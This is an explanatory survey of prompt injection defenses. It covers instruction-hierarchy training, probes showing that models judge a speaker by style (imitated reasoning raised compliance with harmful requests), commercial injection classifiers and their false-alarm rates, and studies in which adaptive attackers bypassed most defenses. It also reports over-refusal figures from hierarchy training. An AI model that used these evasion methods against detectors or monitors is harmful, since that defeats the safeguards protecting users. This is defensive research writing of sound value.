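- **Context synthesis** teaches the model to follow aligned instructions. A language model writes a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and splits it into "write a poem", "use spanish" and "use 20 lines". OpenAI places the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trains the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the developer.
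- **Context ignorance** teaches the model to disregard misaligned instructions. OpenAI trains it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

For tasks like summarizing or translating, OpenAI treated every instruction inside the text as misaligned. It produced training answers by giving a model a temporary system prompt that warned it not to follow such instructions, and discarded the cases where the injection still worked. It then trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning. Google later used its own warning in much the same way for Gemini 2.5.

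For web browsing, OpenAI trained another model to write injections and rewarded it when they confused the target model. OpenAI left out examples of jailbreaks, password theft and injections through tools other than the browser, so that it could test whether the training carried over to them.

### What the ranking achieved

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with these examples and compared it with a version trained the same way but without them. Resistance improved by up to 63% on the kinds of attack covered in training and by up to 34% on other kinds. General abilities stayed about the same. The training also worked much better than a system prompt describing the hierarchy.

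The 63% figure comes from attacks in which a user tries to make the model reveal its system prompt, so it doesn't measure protection against a hostile email. The result on attacks the model wasn't trained on is encouraging, particularly for jailbreaks, which came from public collections. It is weaker evidence for injections through new tools, because OpenAI generated those injections with the same attack-writing model it had used in training.

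The new model also refused too much. It did worse than the comparison model on harmless questions about its system prompt and on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed both tests to be difficult and didn't expect people to notice a difference in ordinary use. They thought more training data would fix the problem, but wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

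Chen and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy as a generalization of StruQ and note that OpenAI used it in a commercial model, GPT-4o mini. Wallace and colleagues emphasize that StruQ's model ignores every instruction in the data, while theirs follows a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones.

This difference mattered less for indirect prompt injection, because the 2024 version of the hierarchy treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as misaligned, which is the same rule StruQ taught. The extra flexibility applied to instructions from developers and users. An assistant that followed the rule strictly would fail when a user asked it to carry out the steps in a file. Wang and colleagues later found this kind of task hard to combine with security.

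### Whether models know who is speaking

A model can resist an injected command in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call role perception and attack memorization. With role perception, the model recognizes that the command came from a web page, which has no authority to give orders. With attack memorization, it recognizes that the command looks like attacks from its training. Only role perception would protect a model against a completely unfamiliar attack.

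Wallace and colleagues inferred from the improvement on untrained attacks that their model had internalized the hierarchy. A success rate alone can't show this, because a model could also resist those attacks without having internalized it. The probes that Ye and colleagues built in 2026 provide more direct evidence, because they measure how a model internally represents who is speaking.

The researchers took users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside the markers for tool results, where a web page or email would go. In four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text was the user's, and never more than 20% that it was a tool result. The markers lowered the user probability somewhat (from 99.7% to 87.6% in one model), but the style of the text affected it much more.

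System prompts, at the top of the hierarchy, were unreliable too. The further text was from the start of the prompt, the less the model's internal activity resembled its response to a system prompt, even when system markers were added. This effect of distance may explain why long system prompts lose influence.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether style affects what models do. They took harmful requests, added text that imitated a model's private reasoning, and sent them to six OpenAI models. Without the imitation, the models complied at most 4% of the time. With it, the three GPT-5 models complied 17% to 52% of the time, and the other three more than 80%.

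Next, they had another language model reword the imitated reasoning so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like the target model. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate test, absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, with success rates of 60% and 63%. The models apparently acted on the text because it sounded like their own reasoning, and its argument had little effect.

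The probe results fit this explanation. On average, the probes assigned the imitated text a 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's actual reasoning. After the rewording, the average for the imitated text fell to 29%.

The fall from 61% to 10% comes from tests in which users asked for harmful content, which is closer to a jailbreak than to a hostile email. The best evidence for ordinary injections is the separate experiment on leaking data, where attacks succeeded more often as the measured confusion rose. The probes covered only four models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may distinguish the sources of their text better, although the imitation worked on several of them.

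In a longer account from June 2026, Ye and colleagues add that leading commercial models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think the models do so by treating their own reasoning as suspect. That would be another form of memorization. It would also make monitoring less reliable, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need the model to act on that reasoning.

Outside the research community, Willison (2026) highlighted the study's rewording result, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the work fascinating in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*. Both quoted the study's prediction that defense will remain a game of whack-a-mole until models genuinely perceive roles.

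The findings may also explain why datamarking did better than delimiters. Hines and colleagues had guessed that their changes push untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations. If models identify a speaker by style, putting a symbol between every two words could help by making the whole text look unlike anything a user would write. Delimiters don't change the words between them. This explanation is still a guess, because Ye and colleagues leave using probes to evaluate defenses for future work.

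### Training with five levels

Researchers have continued to train models on instruction hierarchies, some with more levels. Bolliger and Jäger, at the University of Zurich, used five: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data from tools. This gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with pairs of right and wrong responses, as SecAlign does.

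Ordinary preference training treats every violation as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger instead required the model to favor the right response by a wider margin when the violation was worse. The penalty for each example is

−log σ(*βΔ* − *δ*)

Here *Δ* measures how much more strongly the model favors the right response than it did before this stage of training, *β* is a constant (0.1), and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin *δ* is 0.3 times the number of levels separating the conflicting instructions, times the number of levels below the instruction the model should follow. The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when tool data conflicts with the platform's rules, and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's instructions.

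They also marked each token's level inside the model by adding a learned set of numbers to the token's usual representation. Wallace and colleagues had suggested something similar as future work. Like datamarking, this method places a mark throughout the text, but an attacker can't type the mark.

The trained model followed the higher-ranked instruction in 83.8% of conflicts, compared with 24.5% for the original model. This comparison exaggerates the gain because the original model had never seen the new markers and produced a usable response in only 49% of the conflicts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, the original model chose correctly 66.0% of the time.

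The trained model scored 79.3% on the plain-text version, so removing every marker lowered its score by less than five percentage points. It must have learned to infer much of the ranking from the wording or order of the text. Bolliger and Jäger also conclude that surface features account for a substantial share of the behavior they measured, which fits the role confusion study. An attacker controls the wording of an email, so a model that relies on wording remains exposed.

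The new margins did reduce unnecessary refusals. The trained model refused 5.7% of harmless requests, compared with 12.0% after ordinary preference training, which produced nearly as many correct choices (81.4%). Removing the internal level marks had an even larger effect, raising the refusal rate from 2.4% to 57.6% in a version of the system with simpler margins.

The model was still less accurate when the conflicting instructions came from adjacent levels, such as a user's message and tool data. It chose correctly in 71.9% of those conflicts, compared with 97.5% of conflicts between the platform's rules and tool data. Bolliger and Jäger trained one small model once per configuration, and did not test it as an agent with tools or against attackers who adapt to the defense. They advise against using the method as the only protection.

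## 2023–2025: Security vendors sell classifiers that detect injections

StruQ and the instruction hierarchy both require retraining the model. A company that builds a customer service bot on a model from OpenAI or Google usually can't do that. It controls only what it sends to the model and what it does with the reply. From 2023, security startups offered such companies guardrail classifiers that screen text before it reaches the model. Large technology companies soon released their own.

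Detection is the easiest defense to add to a finished product, although Willison argued in 2022 that it could not solve prompt injection. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani et al., 2025) calls detectors "plug-and-play" because they work with existing models without retraining. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) also calls a detector the easiest defense to deploy, since neither the agent nor its model has to change.

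### How a classifier works

The typical classifier is a small BERT-type model trained to label passages of text rather than write them as a chatbot does. Most makers keep their training data private, but Li and Liu (2024) published their whole training recipe in *InjecGuard*, so their detector, later renamed PIGuard, is a good one to follow step by step.

They started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a BERT-type model with 184 million parameters. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, nearly all from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers use were rare in those datasets, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more examples in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files.

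The finished detector accepts up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) and returns a score for how likely the text is to be an attack. Each check took about 15 milliseconds, while GPT-4o took almost eight seconds when Li and Liu asked it to make the same judgment. For longer documents, the surrounding software may have to split the text and check each piece, as Meta recommends for its classifier.

Jacob and colleagues describe two places to run a detector. An application's developer can run it on everything the application sends to the model, or the model's provider can run it on all incoming requests. The provider has the harder job because it also receives ordinary chatbot conversations. Users rarely attack themselves, so almost every alarm on those conversations would be false.

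In an agent, the classifier usually checks each tool result before the result enters the model's context. When the user asks for a summary of the stranger's email, the software fetches the email and passes it to the classifier. If the classifier flags the email, the software drops it or stops the task and asks a person. Some products also check the model's reply, and Anthropic later built a classifier that checks an agent's actions.

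### What the threshold does

The developer decides how high a score must be before the software blocks the text. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Google's classifier, Model Armor, has three settings. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warns that the most sensitive one carries a high risk of false alarms. It suggests starting with the middle setting to detect injections, and using the least sensitive one for applications such as Gemini Enterprise. Customers can also begin in a mode that records detections without blocking anything.

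False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company's assistant reads a million documents, and 100 of them contain attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents:

- 99% of 100 attacks gives 99 true alarms.
- 1% of 999,900 harmless documents gives 9,999 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. An employee who reviews them would read about 101 harmless documents for every attack.

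Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it led Jacob and colleagues to compare detectors at thresholds that wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard, the best of the existing detectors, caught 9.4% of the attacks in their benchmark. Their own detector caught 65.3%, but it had the advantage of training on another part of the same benchmark. In the invented example, a detector like theirs would catch about 65 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

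A detector can rank prompts well and still block too many legitimate ones. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the documentation for a later version, gives the original Prompt Guard a score of 0.987 on a common measure of ranking, which means that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 98.7% of the time. Yet at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, the same detector caught only 21.2% of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore separates ranking prompts from deciding which ones to block.

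### Protect AI and Lakera

Protect AI, a security startup, released a free prompt injection detector in November 2023 and a second version in April 2024. Both are built on DeBERTa-v3-base, the model Li and Liu used. The company also published LLM Guard, a free library that combines injection detection with other filters, such as one that removes personal data.

Protect AI tested the second version of its detector on private data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, point out that nobody outside the company can verify the figures it published. But many outsiders downloaded the detector and ran their own tests.

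Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, bought Protect AI in 2025. According to *Prompt injection detection tools*, a guide by another vendor, MintMCP, the LLM Guard repository became a read-only archive on 9 July 2026, and teams should treat it as unmaintained.

AI experts from Google and Meta founded Lakera in 2021, according to ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle*. The company sells Lakera Guard as a closed service and runs Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a language model. The game gives Lakera a large supply of attacks written by people.

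Lakera also built its own test, PINT, from 3,007 English inputs, including known attacks, ordinary chat messages, long documents, and harmless texts that resemble injections. In tests from June and July 2024, Lakera reported scores of 98.1% for Lakera Guard, 91.6% for the second version of Protect AI's classifier, and 90.4% for Prompt Guard.

Lakera keeps the PINT inputs private so that no one can train a detector on them, and says it will never train Lakera Guard directly on them. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well the inputs represent real attacks. Some of the inputs come from Gandalf, so the test may favor a detector trained on other Gandalf players' attacks.

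Tests by outsiders were less favorable. In Li and Liu's test, Lakera Guard caught 53% of attacks drawn from PINT and Microsoft's BIPIA benchmark. Still, Palit and Woods (2025) ranked Lakera Guard and Protect AI's LLM Guard as the best overall of seven products. They had identified 13, nine of them closed, but couldn't test the rest because many makers of closed products didn't take part.

The security company Check Point bought Lakera and announced that Lakera's products detect more than 98% of attacks, with a false positive rate below 0.5%, in under 50 milliseconds. At exactly those rates, the invented example would produce about 5,000 false alarms and 98 true ones. *Lakera launches framework for testing LLM security* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) described Lakera as a Check Point subsidiary by November 2025.

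### Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and Google

The large technology companies had other reasons to offer classifiers. Microsoft and Google charge for access to AI models and can sell protection alongside them, while Meta and NVIDIA gave their detectors away.

Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, unrelated to the Berkeley benchmark of nearly the same name, is part of the cloud service Azure AI Content Safety. It looks for both jailbreaks and indirect injections but returns only a label, so customers can't see how close a text came to the threshold.

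Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024 alongside its Llama 3.1 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa-v3-base, a small multilingual model, that detects the same two kinds of attack. Prompt Guard 2 followed in 2025. Meta reported that it caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 21.2% for the first version. A smaller, faster model, which takes about 19 milliseconds per check, caught 88.7%. Meta attributes most of the gain to a change in training that reliably gives the highest scores to texts similar to known attacks. Meta tested the detectors on types of attack that were not in their training data, which is a better test than most makers ran.

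NVIDIA's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect looks for jailbreaks, so it isn't designed to catch a hostile email that asks for nothing forbidden. An existing model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, which a random forest then classifies. Random forests are older than BERT-type classifiers and need much less computation. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) found that the best combination of model and classifier outperformed public alternatives in all but one comparison. They cautioned that only use in real products could show how well it would perform over time.

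Google Cloud sells Model Armor for use with any company's models. In its product overview, Google gives no detection rate and tells customers to test the filter on their own examples. Model Armor examines each prompt and reply separately and doesn't keep track of the conversation, which limits how well it can assess a request whose meaning depends on earlier messages.

### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

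Buyers could easily find claims about how many attacks a detector caught, but had more trouble finding out how often it would interrupt ordinary work. Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this.

The researchers compared word frequencies in attacks and in harmless text to find words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in attacks. After GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise narrowed the list, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. One example in the paper is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. The second version of Protect AI's classifier labeled that question an injection because it gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore".

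| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 97% |
| Protect AI, second version | 43% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 53% |
| PIGuard | 13% | 77% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly all of the attacks, but it also flagged 336 of the 339 harmless sentences.

PIGuard did better because, before testing it, Li and Liu looked for tokens that triggered false alarms. They fed every token in the model's vocabulary to an early version, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the model flagged must have become a trigger in itself. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences with these tokens, added the sentences to the training data and trained the model again from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the detector caught slightly more attacks.

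This fix is clever and inexpensive, but NotInject is a favorable test of it. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training sentences and the test sentences in much the same way, while real users write differently.

Shire and Kim trained their own detectors and tested them on harmless prompts from public collections, limited to topics close to security. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98, where 1 means it caught every attack and raised no false alarms, still flagged about a third of these prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on specially written test prompts, but many remained on the prompts from public collections.

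Shire and Kim also tried every possible threshold, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while wrongly flagging at most 10% of those prompts. They deliberately chose difficult prompts, so a typical product would raise fewer false alarms, but a help desk for programmers or security staff might not.

Newer filters do very well on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged at most 2.65% of any group. These are general safety filters, though, and a filter can pass NotInject by rarely flagging anything. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged only one NotInject sentence but caught just 28% of the attacks.

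### False alarms inside an agent

An agent's classifier mostly reads calendar entries, bank records and confirmation messages, which look nothing like the sentences in NotInject. Liu tested 15 detectors on this kind of text. He ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with no attack present and no language model involved, and got 339 certainly harmless tool results. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results.

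He then added AgentDojo's attacks and measured how many each detector caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless results. He did the same with BIPIA.

| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, second version | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 36.0% |
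| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. Protect AI's detector blocked more than two-thirds of the tasks while flagging under a third of the tool results, because a single task can produce several results. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that the user's password had been updated.

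A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict these results. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, so testing it on those would have given a buyer little warning. But these results did carry over fairly well to τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A company can therefore learn a lot by running a detector on its own agent's harmless tool results before turning on blocking.

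PIGuard scored 95% on BIPIA but 2% on AgentDojo, and its training data may explain the gap. Liu searched that data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including the emails, tables and code around the attacks. None of the attacks in his BIPIA test were among them, but the test inputs came from the same source and had the same form as the ones in the training data.

PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, it caught 52% of those attacks and 56% of the attacks that were not in its training data. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector whose training data included injections in documents and tool results, did best on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

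Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks in Meta's test, but at the same false-alarm rate it detected only 69% on AgentDojo, 58% on τ-bench and 10% on BIPIA. It did raise far fewer false alarms than the first version.

Liu tested only detectors that he could download, so his results don't cover Lakera Guard, Azure Prompt Shield or Model Armor. He also used public attacks that weren't tailored to any detector, so he treats the detection rates as upper limits. Nasr and colleagues had already published tests of four detectors against adaptive attackers in October 2025.

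### The Mindgard–Lancaster study

A group in Britain published the best-known attempt to get past commercial classifiers. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems: Azure Prompt Shield, Prompt Guard, NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, both versions of Protect AI's detector, and Vijil's detector. In some cases, the attacks evaded detection 100% of the time.

An attempt counted as a success if the detector labeled an attack as harmless. The attacks reportedly could still work after getting past the detector, but the success rate measures only the detector's performance. A well-trained main model or a rule that blocks the tool call could still have prevented harm.

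Four of the five authors worked at both the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, and the fifth worked only at Lancaster. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* explains that the company began at Lancaster in 2022 and sells automated security testing. Mindgard therefore has a commercial interest in showing that other companies' protection fails. But anyone can download five of the six detectors and check the results, which makes the study more credible than a vendor's test on private data.

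Hackett and colleagues told the makers about the weaknesses between February 2024 and April 2025, and all the makers agreed to publication. According to Mindgard, Microsoft rated the problem as moderately severe and had introduced stronger protection by October 2024.

Protect AI's second version was harder to evade than its first. The average evasion rate fell from 77% to 20% in one group of tests, but only from 95% to 68% in the other. Customers benefit only if they replace the old version, and LLM Guard's users can no longer count on its maker for the next update.

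### What a cheap filter can do

Classifiers can still be useful against crude attacks. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found that some detectors had moderate to high accuracy on attacks containing explicit instructions but largely missed attacks without them.

The best recent detectors also use little computing power and rarely interrupt legitimate work. Prompt Guard 2's larger version blocked 2% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks and caught more than two-thirds of its attacks. A developer could add it in front of an existing assistant without waiting for the model's maker to act. When new attacks appear, retraining a small classifier takes far less computing than retraining the assistant's main model, and NVIDIA's random forest takes even less.

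A filter like this suits an assistant that can do only limited damage. Having one is a poor reason to give an agent more power, such as permission to send money without asking, because roughly three in ten of AgentDojo's published attacks would still reach the model. Liu recommends combining a detector with defenses that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions.

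## 2025–2026: Retests against attackers who adapt

Their developers tested spotlighting, StruQ and the commercial detectors mostly on fixed sets of attacks. Such a test shows only whether a defense stops those particular attacks, but an attacker whose email fails can reword it and send it again. A defense can also score well because it was trained on text similar to the test, as with PIGuard and BIPIA.

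### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers who work on image classifiers had already been through this. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many groups published defenses that did well against known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such pictures. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 study that broke many more image defenses by adapting the attack to each one. A 2020 study then broke thirteen defenses whose makers had already tried adaptive attacks, but had not tried hard enough to break their own work.

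Some of the same people later worked on prompt injection. Wagner helped design StruQ. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who led the 2020 study, co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. That paper argues that by 2025 testing of language model defenses was worse than testing of image defenses had been ten years earlier. Researchers were reusing old attack prompts or running general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defense.

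Programs that use little compute find attacks on image classifiers far better than people do. But programs that attack language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people often beat them. A serious test of a prompt injection defense therefore needs human attackers as well as automated ones.

### Two early warnings

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defenses, including warnings, delimiters, extra training and Protect AI's detector. The tests used 100 cases and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than half the time against all eight. Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the tailored ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

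Part of this increase came from using a stronger attack. The original attacks were weak, succeeding only 9% of the time on the Llama agent even with no defense. But Zhan and colleagues also compared two kinds of automated attack against a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. On the Vicuna agent, attacks built without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time, while attacks built to evade it succeeded 76% of the time, and most of that difference came from adapting to the defense.

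The attacker in this study could see the inner workings of both the agent's model and the detector, which an outsider can't do with a commercial assistant. The researchers also tested each defense alone and didn't measure its effect on ordinary work.

Two months later, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, criticized the tests that developers had chosen for their defenses. The teams behind StruQ and its successor SecAlign had relied mainly on one injected request, which asked the model to print a fixed phrase. They had also judged answer quality by comparison with a much older model, which can hide large differences between two models that both outperform it.

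Jia and colleagues instead combined many ordinary tasks, such as spotting spam and correcting grammar. The user asked for one task and the attacker for another, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how well the model did the attacker's task. StruQ and SecAlign stopped most handwritten attacks, with scores of 0.14 or less, compared with about 0.5 for the undefended model. Against automated attacks tailored to the defense, StruQ scored 1.00 on both benchmarks, and SecAlign scored 0.46 on one and 0.88 on the other. The automated tests covered only 75 cases because each attack took a lot of computing.

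The defenses also hurt the models' performance on ordinary tasks more than their makers had found. With no attack present, the ordinary model scored 0.65 on the users' tasks in one of the benchmarks, compared with 0.54 for the StruQ version and 0.48 for the SecAlign version. When a language model compared answers, it picked the StruQ version's over the ordinary model's only 22% of the time.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy did badly even against an attack that wasn't tailored to it. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the hierarchy, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks under a handwritten attack. Its scores on users' tasks, with no attack, were 0.71 and 0.73. The model did the attacker's task about as well as it would have done the same kind of task for a user, which shows that it wasn't reliably ranking instructions by their source. The injected tasks were harmless, though,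 so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o mini would have followed a harmful instruction, such as one to forward someone's inbox.

Detectors did no better. Attention Tracker, which detects shifts in the main model's attention, ranked every attack above every harmless text on both benchmarks, but at its working threshold it missed 69% of the attacks on one of them. On both benchmarks, it missed at least 96% of the attacks tailored to evade it.

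### Twelve defenses and two kinds of attacker

These two papers were limited in scope, partly because they tested small models or gave the attacker unusual access. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses with far more resources, and later researchers have treated their paper as the standard to meet. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, and automated attacks beat both at least 96% of the time. The other ten target prompt injection.

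Most of the prompt injection tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo. An automated attacker could try up to 800 injections in each case, learning from the results, and the attack counted as a success if any injection worked. In the table below, the agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the two middle columns and on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in the last. Meta SecAlign has only one pair of results because it is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to resist injections.

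| Family | Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No defense | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompt changes | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt changes | Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | – |
| Guardrail classifiers | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Guardrail classifiers | Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
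| Guardrail classifiers | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Guardrail classifiers | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags an attack if the agent makes the same tool calls, since only the untrusted text could have prompted them.

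Some of the study's best-known figures come from other combinations of model and defense. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. When spotlighting was added to Meta SecAlign, the fixed attack succeeded in 1% of cases and the adaptive attack in 99%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and MELON as the defense, attacks succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design.

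StruQ and Data Sentinel were evaluated on different benchmarks. The automated attacker beat StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text distracts a second model from repeating a secret word. With this defense in place, the attacker still got the main model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest evidence against fixed tests. The fixed attack never succeeded on that model, even with no defense, so any product tested this way would have scored perfectly. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of the same cases.

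They also complicate the paper's conclusion that prompt-based defenses add nothing to an undefended model. Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise the rates on this model, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini solved from 74% to 39%.

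### The contest

The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defenses, and most came in pairs, one with a defense and one without. Contestants didn't know which model or defense they faced, but they could watch the agent work and revise their text after each attempt, and they beat every challenge.

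On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people because it pools everyone's attempts and gives the program a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

The success rate per submission was often very low. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. A defense like that would stop nearly everyone who tried only once. Spotlighting showed no such benefit, and on four of six models, submissions succeeded more often with it than without it. The increase is probably due to chance or a difference in who tried, since the comparison used a single scenario, but the results give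 a buyer no reason to expect much protection from spotlighting.

### How far the result reaches

Successful attacks rarely needed as many as 800 attempts, which matters because few criminals will make that many at one inbox. Half of the successful attacks against spotlighting on Gemini took 14 attempts or fewer, compared with 13 for Gemini with no defense. The highest median was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude cases in which the attacker never succeeded.

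A better objection is that Nasr and colleagues, when testing detectors, let the attacking program see each detector's confidence score and decision, while a stranger who sends an email usually sees neither. The stranger could still practice on Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard or PIGuard, which anyone can download, but would have to guess which product the victim uses and how the rest of the assistant works.

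The figures can't be used to rank the products either, and the researchers didn't intend them to be. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and used different benchmarks for different makers. Results on one model and one benchmark, such as the Gemini columns above, are easier to compare, but the program's success also varied a lot from run to run.

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that keeps untrusted text from changing an agent's plan, wasn't among the twelve defenses tested. Five of its ten designers co-wrote the study, so a reader might suspect favoritism. But according to the paper, an agent that settles its plan before reading anything untrusted is certain to resist the attack in most of the selected scenarios, so testing it would reveal nothing new. The paper adds that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent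 can do, and it suggests testing them on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. This explanation is reasonable, but CaMeL still hasn't undergone the test that the other defenses failed.

A 90% success rate here means that a persistent attacker eventually got through in 90% of scenarios, not that nine in ten hostile emails work. The study doesn't measure how many real attackers are this persistent, and Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful layer against unsophisticated attacks. The study does undermine any promise that a product reduces prompt injection to nearly zero, at least when that promise is based on a fixed test.

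Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called fixed example attacks "an almost useless way to evaluate these defenses". The paper ends with the hope that better testing will lead to reliable defenses. Willison didn't expect any soon because the tested defenses had failed so completely. He recommended limiting what agents can do instead.

### Cheaper attackers and newer models

In 2026 several groups asked how much of this depended on a powerful attacker. Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker with a small budget and ran it against ten defenses. Its only feedback was whether its injections had worked, and it had no information about which defense was installed or exactly what the user would ask. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. That is much lower than the 71% in the 2025 study, although the models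 and cases differed, and it is probably closer to what an ordinary attacker could achieve. Five defenses stopped almost all fixed attacks on that model, but only one of them, Progent, also held up against the adaptive ones. Progent restricts tool calls by rules outside the model.

Their attacks also worked considerably better when users let the material determine which action to take, as in the open-ended requests that Wang and colleagues had found hard to secure.

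*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published defenses on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the most successful of six adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

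Those averages probably overstate the effect of adaptation. He and colleagues measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but to save computing they ran the adaptive ones on only 40, from what they call a vulnerable subset. If those cases were easier to attack, they account for some of the increase. The team was also promoting its own defense, a model trained to check each action against the user's request. It kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, but the 2020 image study is a good reason to wait until another team has tried to break it.

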